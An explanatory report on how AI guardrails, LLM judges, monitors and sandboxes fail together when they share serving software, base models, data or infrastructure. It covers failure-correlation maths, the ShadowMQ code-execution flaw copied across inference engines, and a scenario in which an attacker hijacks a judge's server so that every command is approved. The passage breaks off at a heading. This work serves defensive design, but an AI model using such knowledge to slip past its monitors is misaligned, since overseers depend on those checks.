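# Common-mode failures when AI safety layers share code and infrastructure with the AI

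## What is a common-mode failure, and what do an AI and its safety layers share?

A common-mode failure occurs when two or more parts of a system fail from the same cause. The term comes from engineering, and nuclear plant designers were using it by the 1970s. Common-mode failures matter most in systems that rely on backups. For example, a hospital may buy a second generator in case the first breaks, but one flood can stop both if they are in the same basement.

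AI developers also rely on backups. They surround a language model with filters, monitoring software and restricted computing environments, and expect one of these to catch what another lets through. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it works only to the extent that the layers fail in different circumstances. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined how far seven techniques for giving AI models the right aims overlap in seven ways they can fail. They point out that using several techniques would add no protection if all of them failed in exactly the same ways.

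The same reasoning applies to the software around a model. *AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the system through which it acts, which comprises the surrounding software, infrastructure, permissions and human oversight. Safety layers are part of that system and often run on the same parts of it as the model they check.

### Guardrails, monitors and sandboxes

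The guarded model is the AI model that the safety layers check or contain. A safety layer is any guardrail, monitor or sandbox around it.

A guardrail is a filter or classifier that blocks or changes harmful inputs, outputs or actions. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Some guardrails read the prompt before the model does, some look at the model's internal state while it computes, and some read the answer before the user sees it. They use fixed rules, statistical classifiers or another language model's verdict. The survey counts a jailbreak as successful only if it defeats both the guardrail and the model's own training. This makes jailbreaking harder, unless a prompt that defeats one also defeats the other.

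A monitor watches what the model does and raises alerts, but doesn't necessarily block anything. Many monitors read records of messages and commands. Others use a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations (the numbers the model computes between input and output).

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that keeps the model's actions from reaching certain files, networks and machines. It applies the same limits whether or not a command is harmful, so a bad command that gets past every guardrail still does limited damage.

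Companies usually combine several safety layers. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a common industrial arrangement that first moderates inputs, then sends risky requests to more cautious modes, monitors outputs and validates what agents do. The evidence that such arrangements work comes mostly from testing, and the paper stresses that guardrails rarely guarantee safety. A developer who knows that each layer misses some problems is therefore relying on the other layers to catch them.

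### A running example: the coding-agent service

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, a language model that reads a customer's code, writes changes and runs commands. A customer asks it to repair a failing test. An input classifier reads the request and every file and web page the agent later opens, and rejects text that looks like an attack. The agent then proposes a command. An LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's text or actions, approves or refuses the command. Approved commands run in a sandbox that holds a copy of the customer's code and cannot connect to the company's other machines. An output classifier checks the agent's reply before the customer sees it. A log store records every step, and monitoring software searches the records and alerts staff if something looks wrong.

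The two classifiers and the judge are guardrails, and the log store and its software make up the monitor. This design looks strong. An attacker who hides an instruction in a code comment has to get it past the input classifier, get the model to follow it, get the resulting command past the judge, and then do something useful from inside the sandbox before the staff respond to an alert.

### Which faults redundancy covers

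Redundancy means having more than one component that can do a job, so that work continues if one fails. How much it helps depends on the kind of fault, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US government lab, explains in a report on nuclear plant control systems. Hardware ages and breaks at random, so a second machine will probably still be running when the first one fails. Software fails because of design faults rather than wear, and every copy has the same faults. If the coding-agent company runs two copies of its input classifier, it can lose a server and still have a classifier, but a prompt that gets past one copy will also get past the other.

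A second layer can add more protection if it works by a different method. One early type of guardrail measures how improbable a piece of text looks. It catches attacks that end in machine-generated gibberish but, as Wang and colleagues note, little else. A second filter of this type adds nothing against a fluently written malicious request, but a classifier based on meaning might stop it. Engineers use "diversity" to mean building layers by different methods or from different parts, so that they are less likely to share a fault. When layers fail independently, their miss rates (the share of dangerous cases that each one lets through) multiply, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, so several mediocre layers can provide good protection together.

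In ORNL's account, a joint failure requires an undetected fault shared by several systems and an event that triggers it in all of them. The fault can lie dormant for years. It may come from a mistake in the written requirements, a design limit that nobody allowed for, or an implementation error. The trigger may be a particular sequence of inputs, a human action, an outside event such as a power surge, or a particular date or time. The coding-agent service could have many such pairs of faults and triggers. For example, the company might have built both the input classifier and the judge from the same incomplete list of dangerous commands. The trigger would then be the first dangerous command missing from the list. Or several layers might use the same security certificate, in which case the trigger would be its expiry date.

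Attackers make the problem worse for language models than it is in a power plant. The conditions that trigger a software fault in a plant generally arise by chance, but people who attack language models search for such conditions deliberately. Wang and colleagues list several programs that automate the search by refining a prompt repeatedly until it works.

### Common cause, common mode and cascade

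Engineers use three terms for failures that are linked, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard for safety electronics in cars, defines all of them:

- **Common-cause failure:** two or more elements fail as a direct result of one event or root cause. If the cloud region that hosts the coding-agent service loses power, the classifiers stop answering and the log store loses records. The cause is the same, though the layers fail in different ways.
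- **Common-mode failure:** a common-cause failure in which the elements also fail in the same manner. Both classifiers label the same malicious text as harmless because both contain the same bug.
- **Cascading failure:** one element fails and thereby makes another fail. The log store runs out of disk space, the judge hangs while it waits to write its record, and commands pile up behind the judge.

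Real events can combine common-cause and cascading failures. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a flood in Rome that knocked out a telecommunications centre's main power and backup generators together. That failure then cascaded and took out airport check-in.

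Definitions also vary between organizations. ISO distinguishes cascades from common-cause failures but allows that a cascade may start one. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, lists an unintended cascade among typical common causes, along with design deficiencies, maintenance errors and natural phenomena. *Common mode failures* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, requires only that the items fail in the same way, and the causes may differ. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once used "common-mode failure" for any causally related failures of redundant or separate equipment, including knock-on failures, but ORNL records that the commission has since moved to "common-cause". *Technical Note*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, complained that the latter term "means different things to different people".

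From here on, this report uses "common-mode failure" in the broad sense, to mean any joint failure of two or more layers from a shared cause, whether or not they fail in the same way. A cascade counts if it disables several layers through something they share.

Layers can fail at different times and still count as failing together. Under the nuclear standards that ORNL reviews, failures coincide if the time between them is too short for repairs. That time can be long if nobody notices the first failure, because nobody will start repairing it. According to the IAEA glossary, a broken backup may show no sign of trouble until it is tested or needed in an emergency. If the coding-agent company's log store stopped recording last week and nobody noticed, a mistake by the judge today is part of a double failure.

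### What the layers may share with the guarded model

A shared dependency is a component, service, credential or model that two or more layers need in order to work. Nuclear regulators faced an early version of this problem in plants that used the same sensors to run the reactor and to shut it down in an emergency. NRC's *Item C-13*, an entry in the US regulator's list of safety issues, began as a concern about identical components in identical conditions and later expanded to cover those shared sensors. A wrong sensor reading can cause the control system to put the reactor in a dangerous state and also keep the protection system from detecting it. In an AI service, the guarded model corresponds to the control system and the safety layers correspond to the protection system.

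The table lists what they may have in common, from the bottom of the coding-agent service upwards.

| Shared dependency | What it is | How one fault can reach several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The servers and chips that run the guarded model, the classifiers and the judge | A machine that breaks or miscalculates affects every program on it |
| Cloud region | A group of data centres in one area, run by a cloud provider | A power or network fault cuts off guardrails, sandbox and log store together |
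| Identity and secrets service | The service that checks which program is calling and hands out keys and passwords | An outage stops the layers from connecting to one another; a stolen key may open several of them |
| Package mirror | An in-house copy of public software libraries, from which machines install code | A tampered library can enter both the sandbox and the guardrails' own servers |
| Serving stack | The software and hardware that run a trained model and return its outputs | A bug affects the guarded model and every guardrail that is itself a model |
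| Tokenizer | The program that cuts text into the numbered units a language model reads | Text that one model receives in misleading pieces reaches the others in the same pieces |
| Base model | A trained model from which developers make other models by further training | A disguise that works on the agent may work on the judge |
| Training data | The examples from which the models learned | An attack absent from the examples is unfamiliar to every model |
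| Authors | The people or AI that write the code | One mistaken assumption turns up in several layers |

The rows near the bottom of the service are familiar to anyone who runs a website. The upper rows are harder to spot, because two programs can run on separate machines, under separate accounts, and still make the same mistakes because of how they were trained. Shared authorship of the code is the easiest to overlook. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, drawing on 23 models, write 48 programs to one specification in three programming languages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that they found substantial common-mode failure among the programs. A company that has AI write its agent software, filters and tests should not assume that using a different model for each will make their errors independent.

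An AI and its safety layers can share more or less, and there is no settled way to measure how much. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that a guardrail built on a large AI model is useful only to the extent that its safety signal is independent of the system it checks, and that metrics of shared failure risk are needed. Listing the shared parts is a first step towards such a metric, but it doesn't show how likely a shared failure is, because a shared part does harm only when it contains a fault and something triggers that fault.

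### What one shared fault can do

**Every layer misses the same danger**, and nothing crashes or raises an alarm. ISO illustrates this with a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a gap of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift together, the gap stays small and the system keeps using a wrong temperature. Agreement between guardrails can mislead in the same way. When the input classifier and the judge both pass a malicious instruction, staff see two approvals, which look like good evidence that the instruction is safe.

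**The safety layer stops and traffic passes.** Depending on its design, a layer that stops working either fails open, letting traffic through unchecked, or fails closed, blocking it. Security engineers generally treat failing open as a weakness, and MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* defines it more broadly, as falling back to a less secure state than other available options. But if the judge fails closed, the coding agent can't work until the judge is running again.

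Products differ in whether they fail open, letting traffic through when a guardrail fails, or fail closed, blocking it. According to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, the documentation for a guardrail that plugs into a gateway for language models, the gateway returns an error by default if it cannot reach the guardrail, and one line of configuration reverses this. Cisco AI Defense's *Fail modes* describes a product called DefenseClaw that has one setting for bad responses from the guardrail and another for no response at all. Both fail open by default, so an operator who changes only the first still lets traffic through when the guardrail does not respond. Overload can trigger these settings before anyone has thought about them. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an engineering blog post, observes that companies tend to give guardrails a fraction of the main model's capacity, so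 a surge of traffic overloads the guardrail first and its requests time out. Neither failing open nor failing closed helps with a shared blind spot, because a classifier that calls dangerous text harmless is still responding and does not trigger either setting.

**The safety layer does the damage or lets the attacker in.** Safety layers are programs too, and some have broad permissions. The software that manages the sandbox, for example, can start and stop machines. The input classifier has to process hostile text, so anyone who can send a request can try to exploit a flaw in its parsing code. A faulty update to a monitor can crash the servers it watches. The log store holds copies of everything the agent has read, which may include customers' passwords. If it accepts the same key as the sandbox manager, an attacker who steals the key from one can get into the other.

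## How much protection is lost when layers fail together?

Suppose the coding-agent company tests its input classifier and its LLM judge on a large set of attacks and finds that each misses 5%. If they miss independently, the judge also misses 5% of the attacks that got past the classifier, so 0.25% of all attacks get past both. In general, the joint miss rate of two independent layers is the product of their miss rates, p₁ × p₂ (the product rule). Each further independent layer with a 5% miss rate divides the remaining risk by 20.

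Two layers are independent if knowing that one missed a case gives no information about whether the other missed it. If a classifier and a judge each miss 5% of attacks, the product rule for independent layers predicts that both will miss 0.25%. But if the judge misses half of the attacks that get past the classifier, both miss 2.5%, ten times the prediction. Each layer's own test score is the same in either case, so detecting the difference requires running both layers on the same cases and counting the ones that both miss.

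### Correlated misses

A single number, the correlation φ (the Greek letter phi), can describe how far the misses of two layers overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates of the two layers, and φ is the ordinary correlation between their scores when each layer scores 1 for a case it misses and 0 for a case it catches. When φ is 0, the formula reduces to the product rule. A positive φ means that the layers tend to miss the same cases, and a negative φ means that each tends to catch what the other misses. The square root is the product of the two layers' standard deviations, each equal to √(p(1 − p)) for a layer with miss rate p. Multiplying it by φ gives the covariance, which is the gap between the real joint miss rate and the product p₁p₂.

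For the classifier and the judge, each with a miss rate of 0.05, the square root is 0.0475. A φ of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.25% to about 0.7%, and a φ of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%. The proportional increase is larger for better layers. If each layer misses only 1%, a φ of 0.1 multiplies the joint miss rate by about 11, and if each misses 0.1%, the same φ multiplies it by about 100. A company that improves its layers without reducing their correlation gets a safer stack, but the joint miss rate becomes a larger multiple of what the product rule predicts.

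φ can reach 1 only if the miss rates are equal, because two columns with different numbers of 1s can't be identical. Say the classifier misses 1% of attacks and the judge misses 20%. Even if the judge misses everything that the classifier misses, there is another 19% that only the judge misses, and these cases pull the correlation down. With p₁ as the smaller miss rate, the highest possible value is

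φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

which comes to 0.20 for this pair. A φ of 0.2 looks weak, yet here it would mean that the judge catches nothing the classifier doesn't. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of the rules and LLM judges that approve agents' actions, therefore reports each φ both as it stands and as a share of its maximum.

Below that maximum, a correlated layer still adds some protection. At a φ of 0.5, the judge with a 5% miss rate catches nearly half of what the classifier lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that adding a layer helps whenever it blocks anything the existing layer lets through, and that correlation only reduces the gain.

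They also note that the formula holds for layers that receive the same input, whereas real layers usually run in sequence and may change what later layers receive. In the coding-agent service, the classifier reads a file, and the judge reads a command that the agent wrote after reading that file. The company can still use the formula if it counts a whole attack, from the hidden instruction to the resulting command, as one case. During testing, the classifier would then have to record its verdicts without blocking anything, or the judge would never be tested on the attacks that the classifier stops.

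### A cause that hits every layer

φ measures an overlap but doesn't identify where it comes from. Reliability engineers often work from the other end and start with the cause. Zio (2025), a professor at the Politecnico di Milano, gives the example of a system that works as long as any one of its components works, where each component fails with probability 0.2. With 15 components, the product rule puts the chance of total failure at about 3 in 100 billion. If they all run on a power supply that fails with probability 1 in 100,000, the system fails at least that often, which is some 300,000 times the predicted rate. Most of the 15 components are then nearly useless. Eight would give a failure probability of about 1.3 in 100,000, and the other seven only bring it down to 1.0.

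This kind of calculation works when engineers know what the layers share and how often it fails. The coding-agent company could do it for its identity service, which has a record of outages, but not for a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed yet. For causes like the latter, engineers add a general allowance. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the most widely used one, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975.

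The model splits a component's failures into those that are its own and those that come from a cause that hits every component. β is the fraction of failures in the shared group. Equivalently, it is the probability that a given failure is a shared one. For two safety layers with the same miss rate p, both miss a case either because the shared cause strikes, with probability βp, or because each fails on its own:

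joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Take a miss rate of 0.01 and a β of 0.1. The shared cause contributes 0.001 and the separate failures contribute 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, against 0.0001 under independence. More layers barely help if they share the same cause:

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
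| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001081 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.001000 |

The third layer cuts the risk by about 7% here, compared with a hundredfold if the layers failed independently. No number of further layers can push the rate below βp, which is 0.001. Further layers also add false alarms because, as Yang notes, any single layer can raise one. If ten layers each independently block 2% of harmless commands, customers have 18% of their harmless commands blocked.

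The formula can also help the company decide where to focus its effort. Halving the independent misses in each of its two layers lowers the joint miss rate from 0.00108 to 0.00102. Halving β while keeping each layer's overall miss rate the same lowers the joint rate from 0.00108 to 0.0006.

The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel, so, as Rausand and Lundteigen observe, the shared term is the same whether a system needs one working channel out of two or two out of three. This simplification matters for AI systems because a tokenizer fault might affect both classifiers but not the sandbox, and a single β would then overstate the danger. Several later models, such as the multiple Greek letter model, have separate parameters for causes that hit two, three or more components.

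Fleming's model was also meant for identical components. Engineers who apply it to different ones often use the geometric mean of the failure rates (for two rates, the square root of their product), but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that this can give unrealistic results when the rates are far apart. For example, if one guardrail misses 0.01% of cases and another misses 50%, the geometric mean is about 0.7%. A β of 0.1 then gives a joint miss rate of more than 0.07%, which is impossible because the two guardrails can't both miss more cases than the better one misses alone. β is also usually an estimate, made using checklists in safety standards.

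### Cases that are hard for everyone

Layers can fail together even when they share no parts. The NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Its argument applies to guardrails with little change.

Imagine all the guardrails that developers might build for a given job. For each dangerous case x, let θ(x) be the share of these guardrails that would miss it. An obvious attack has a θ close to 0, and a cleverly disguised one might have a θ of 0.8. Now pick two guardrails at random, with no connection between the teams that built them. On any particular case their misses are independent, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all the cases that come up, and by a standard identity

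E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over cases and Var the variance. The first term on the right is the product rule. The variance is never negative, so on average separately built guardrails can't beat the product rule. They match it only if every case is equally hard, apart from cases that never arise.

Suppose 95% of cases are easy, and each guardrail misses an easy case with probability 0.01. The other 5% are hard, and each guardrail misses a hard case with probability 0.81. Each guardrail then misses 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 5% of cases, as in the example at the start. Both miss 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.81², or 3.3%, whereas the product rule predicts 0.25%. Here φ is 0.64, even though the guardrails share no code, data or servers.

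The reason is that a miss is evidence that the case is hard. Only 5% of all cases are hard, but 81% of the cases that one guardrail misses are hard, and the other guardrail will probably miss those too. Eckhardt and Lee make the same point with coins. Two coins both have a 0.4 chance of tails in one condition and a 0.6 chance in another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

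This effect can be large even when the miss rate is low, because it depends on how unevenly the misses are spread across demands. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which 99% of demands never cause any program to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on only 0.58% of demands, but a pair fails together on 0.37%, which is 110 times the rate expected if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a majority-vote system would need to get its failure probability below one in a billion. With an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 per program, it would need 5 if failures were independent and 17 under the distribution of difficulty that they thought plausible.

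Hard cases limit what a company can gain by moving its guardrails to separate servers or buying them from separate vendors. They also make overlapping failures hard to interpret. If two LLM judges miss the same attacks, they may have inherited a blind spot from a model they both derive from, or the attacks may be difficult to catch. Yang warns against taking overlap as proof of a shared mechanism, even if it remains after adjusting for difficulty.

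### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's guardrails all come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to components built by deliberately different methods. Method A has its own difficulty function, θ_A, and method B has another, θ_B. For one component from each, the joint failure rate is

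E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The variance term is now a covariance, which can be negative. If method A tends to fail where method B does well, the two can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If the numbers from the last example stay the same but each method has its own hard 5% of cases, the joint miss rate depends on how much the two sets overlap. With no overlap, both layers miss only 0.09% of cases, about a third of what the product rule gives. If half of the hard cases are shared, the joint miss rate is 1.7%, nearly seven times the product. Sharing only half of the hard cases thus recovers about half of the lost protection, and recovering the rest depends on removing the remaining shared weaknesses. A common base model or common training data is harmful if it makes θ_A and θ_B high on the same cases.

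Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify relying on a negative covariance in a real application. They know of one example, from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers planted errors in programs. They do expect different methods to have at least somewhat different difficulty functions, which is enough to make a mixed pair better than a pair from a single method if the methods are equally good.

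Replacing a layer with a less correlated one can reduce protection if the new layer misses more cases on its own. Suppose the company replaces one of its two guardrails with a very different one that misses 70% of all cases, easy or hard. Its misses are independent of the other guardrail's, so φ is 0, but the joint miss rate is 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5%. The original pair, though correlated, let through only 3.3%, so a manager who chose layers by correlation alone would pick the worse stack.

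Littlewood and Miller also advise dividing methods as evenly as possible among components when any one working component is enough and the methods are otherwise equal. With five components and three methods, for example, a designer should use two, two and one rather than three, one and one. No such rule holds for systems that need two out of three components to agree, where a mix of methods can even do worse than a single method. A company that combines three LLM judges by majority vote therefore can't assume that results for systems where any one layer can block also apply to its judges.

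### How many layers is a stack worth?

A joint miss rate of 3.3% is hard to judge without knowing how good the layers are. Yang's solution is to convert it into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would give the same result:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For two independent layers, n is exactly 2. For the two guardrails in the Eckhardt–Lee example, g is 0.05 and the joint miss rate is 0.0329, so n is 3.41 / 3.00, or about 1.14. The company's two guardrails therefore give only a little more protection than one. This figure isn't extreme, since pairs of LLM judges in Yang's tests were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers.

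Complete overlap gives n = 1 only when the layers have equal miss rates. A stack can't miss more than its best layer does, so n can't fall below ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g), which rises above 1 as the miss rates move apart. The table shows n for the pairs from this section.

| Pair of layers | Miss rates | Joint miss rate | Floor | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hard cases | 5% and 5% | 3.3% | 1 | 1.14 |
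| Half of the hard cases the same | 5% and 5% | 1.7% | 1 | 1.36 |
| Independent | 5% and 5% | 0.25% | 1 | 2 |
| No hard cases in common | 5% and 5% | 0.09% | 1 | 2.34 |
| Shared cause, β = 0.1 | 1% and 1% | 0.11% | 1 | 1.48 |
| The weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses | 1% and 20% | 1% | 1.48 | 1.48 |

The last two rows have the same n, but the second layer helps in only one of them. With the shared cause, it cuts the miss rate to about a ninth. In the bottom row, it doesn't reduce the miss rate at all, and n reflects only the difference between the two layers' miss rates. Yang therefore also rescales n so that complete overlap gives 0 and independence gives 1, which puts the shared-cause pair at 0.48 and the bottom pair at 0. The limit in the beta-factor model also looks starker when expressed as n. With a β of 0.1 and a miss rate of 0.01, a stack of a hundred layers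 has an n of 1.5.

A high n doesn't make a stack safe, because n is designed to exclude the layers' accuracy. Two independent guardrails that each miss half of all attacks score a perfect 2 and let a quarter of the attacks through.

### What the formulas assume

All of these results are averages over some mix of cases, and they hold only while the mix stays the same. Eckhardt and Lee's model explicitly assumes that inputs arrive independently from one unchanging distribution, but an attacker can change that distribution. In the worked example, an attacker who learns to send only hard cases gets past each guardrail 81% of the time and past both 66% of the time. Because these cases are all equally hard, the misses are independent, so φ is 0 and n is exactly 2. Both values indicate full independence even though most attacks get through. Yang accordingly describes φ and n as properties of a set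 of test cases, not of the worst case. Separate tests are needed for attackers who adapt to a stack.

The layers also have to stay the same. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper from City University in London, describes the earlier models as static snapshots and examines what happens as developers debug their programs. Testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The coding-agent company would face this trade-off if it patched every guardrail against one list of known attacks. Each guardrail would miss fewer attacks, but the attacks they still missed would increasingly be ones that weren't on the list.

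Nobody can observe θ(x) for a real guardrail, since that would take many separately built guardrails run on the same case. Eckhardt and Lee's result also describes the average pair, and a particular pair may be much better or worse. A company therefore has to measure the joint miss rate of its own layers, and the lower that rate is, the larger the test it needs. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure before anyone can be 99% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000, and about 46,000 for at most once in 10,000. Yang's study had 560 actions that the layers should have blocked. With that many cases, two layers that each miss 1% would more likely than not show no joint misses, whether they were independent or had a β of 0.1.

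## What happens when the model and its guardrails run on the same software?

A trained language model is a large file of numbers that needs a serving stack, the software and hardware that run it, to produce output. If the model and its guardrails use the same serving stack, one fault there can corrupt both the model's answers and the checks on them, or give an attacker control of both.

### What a serving stack does

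In the coding-agent service, a customer's request first reaches an API gateway, a program that checks the customer's key, chooses a model and forwards the request. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets a program call many models in one format.

Behind the gateway, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang runs the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chips must read the model's numbers from memory. That takes about as long for one request as for several dozen, so the engine groups requests from different customers into a batch and computes their next tokens together. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), and a compiler translates the model's operations into instructions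 for a particular chip. Large models don't fit on one chip, so the engine splits them across several and uses a messaging library to pass data between processes and machines. At the end of each step, a sampler picks the next token from the probabilities the model computed.

An LLM judge is a language model, so it needs all of these parts. A company that already runs an engine for its agent can add a judge with little extra work. The judge can run on the agent's chips when they are idle, staff have only one set of updates to install, and the gateway can route every request through the guardrails. A second engine would cost money and have its own bugs. Companies rarely publish how their guardrails are set up, so these incentives are the main reason to think sharing is common.

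Some safety layers need to share less software with the model they guard. A filter with fixed rules can run on an ordinary server without an inference engine, but a probe has to share the model's engine because the activations it reads exist only there.

### ShadowMQ: one flaw in several engines

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, found a security flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications with language models. Llama Stack sent data between programs using pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data, so reading (deserializing) a message can run code that the sender put in it. This is acceptable between programs that trust each other, but Llama Stack didn't check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

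The researchers then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. All of them passed pickled messages through ZeroMQ, a popular messaging library, without checking the sender. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, published the following timeline, and listed two projects that had not fully fixed the problem by then.

| Software | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|
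| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with a format based on JSON, which carries only data |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a check that the sender of each message holds a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | None given | Incomplete fixes |
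| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research engine | None given | No fix |

A data-only format gives more protection than a key check because it removes the dangerous feature. A key check only limits who can use that feature, and it stops working if the key leaks. vLLM's change protects operators who update and accept the default, but not those who keep the old engine.

The flaw spread because developers copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both. Oligo says this happened because open-source AI projects compete on speed and routinely borrow from one another, and because the documentation for risky functions seldom warns about them, rather than because developers were careless. Code-writing models make the problem worse by repeating common examples, including unsafe ones.

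If the coding-agent company had run its agent on vLLM and its judge on SGLang so that no single bug could affect both, the two engines would still have had the same vulnerability. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even teams who work separately tend to fail on the same hard cases, and these teams were not working separately. The second engine might still have helped with other faults, such as a crash in vLLM's batching code. But the company would have had to trace where the code came from to learn which faults the engines shared, because it couldn't tell from the vendors' names.

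An attacker who runs code on the judge's server could make the judge approve every command. The input classifier would not help, because the attack arrives over the engine's internal messaging connection and never appears in a prompt. The logs might show only ordinary approvals. These consequences are an inference from what the flaw allows. Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but described no criminal use of the flaw.

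Restricting network access would have protected every engine, regardless of its code. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers, and recommends closing them off and authenticating senders. In the coding-agent service, the sandbox already keeps the agent from connecting to other machines, so a hijacked agent could not send messages to the judge's engine. The sandbox limits damage even if the engine's code is flawed.

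### How many known flaws are there, and where?

ShadowMQ is only one family of flaws. For their supply-chain study, Wang and colleagues collected 529 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects that people use to build and run language-model systems. About half (50.3%) were in the application layer, which includes gateways, agent frameworks and user interfaces. Another 42.7% were in the model layer, which includes training, serving and monitoring tools, and the rest were in tools for handling data.

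The counts for some of the components were:

| Component | Projects | Vulnerabilities | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and operations tools | 11 | 124 | 11.3 |
| Applications and user interfaces | 21 | 210 | 10 |
| Gateway | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Training frameworks | 9 | 67 | 7.4 |
| Model serving | 9 | 21 | 2.3 |

The logging and operations tools, which companies use to monitor their models, had about five times as many reported vulnerabilities per project as the serving engines. An attacker can therefore use a monitoring tool to break into the system.

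The vulnerability counts partly reflect where people looked, because 348 of the 529 came from huntr, a site that pays people for finding bugs. The averages therefore don't show that monitoring tools are five times worse. The counts also don't show how much the projects share their flaws. If five engines contain the same copied mistake, a database lists five vulnerabilities, and the total doesn't distinguish them from five unrelated ones.

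Only 98 of the flaws (18.5%) were specific to language models, such as unsafe loading of model files. The rest were problems that affect all sorts of software, such as poor access control. Testing a guardrail with jailbreaks will not find these, because they are not in the model.

Wang and colleagues also examined 63,243 language-model services reachable from the public internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three projects, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services, so a single flaw in a popular project can affect thousands of organizations that have no other connection. The 45.6% figure probably overstates the danger for a company like the one in the example, since a careful operator would not expose its engine to the internet.

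### Errors that raise no alarm

A serving stack can also damage outputs without being attacked or crashing. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version, which could take in a million tokens at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change raised the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so if one message went to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation probably did too.

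The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. Some users who wrote in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected the Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

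The third bug involved a compiler and took longest to understand. The models computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPUs work natively with 32-bit numbers, and the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. The two formats round differently. For example, probabilities of 0.3001 and 0.3005 remain distinct in the 32-bit format, but the 16-bit format rounds both to about 0.3008. Different operations could therefore rank different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from consideration.

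In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for an early symptom. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The bug was a dormant fault of the kind ORNL describes.

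#### Why the tests missed the bugs

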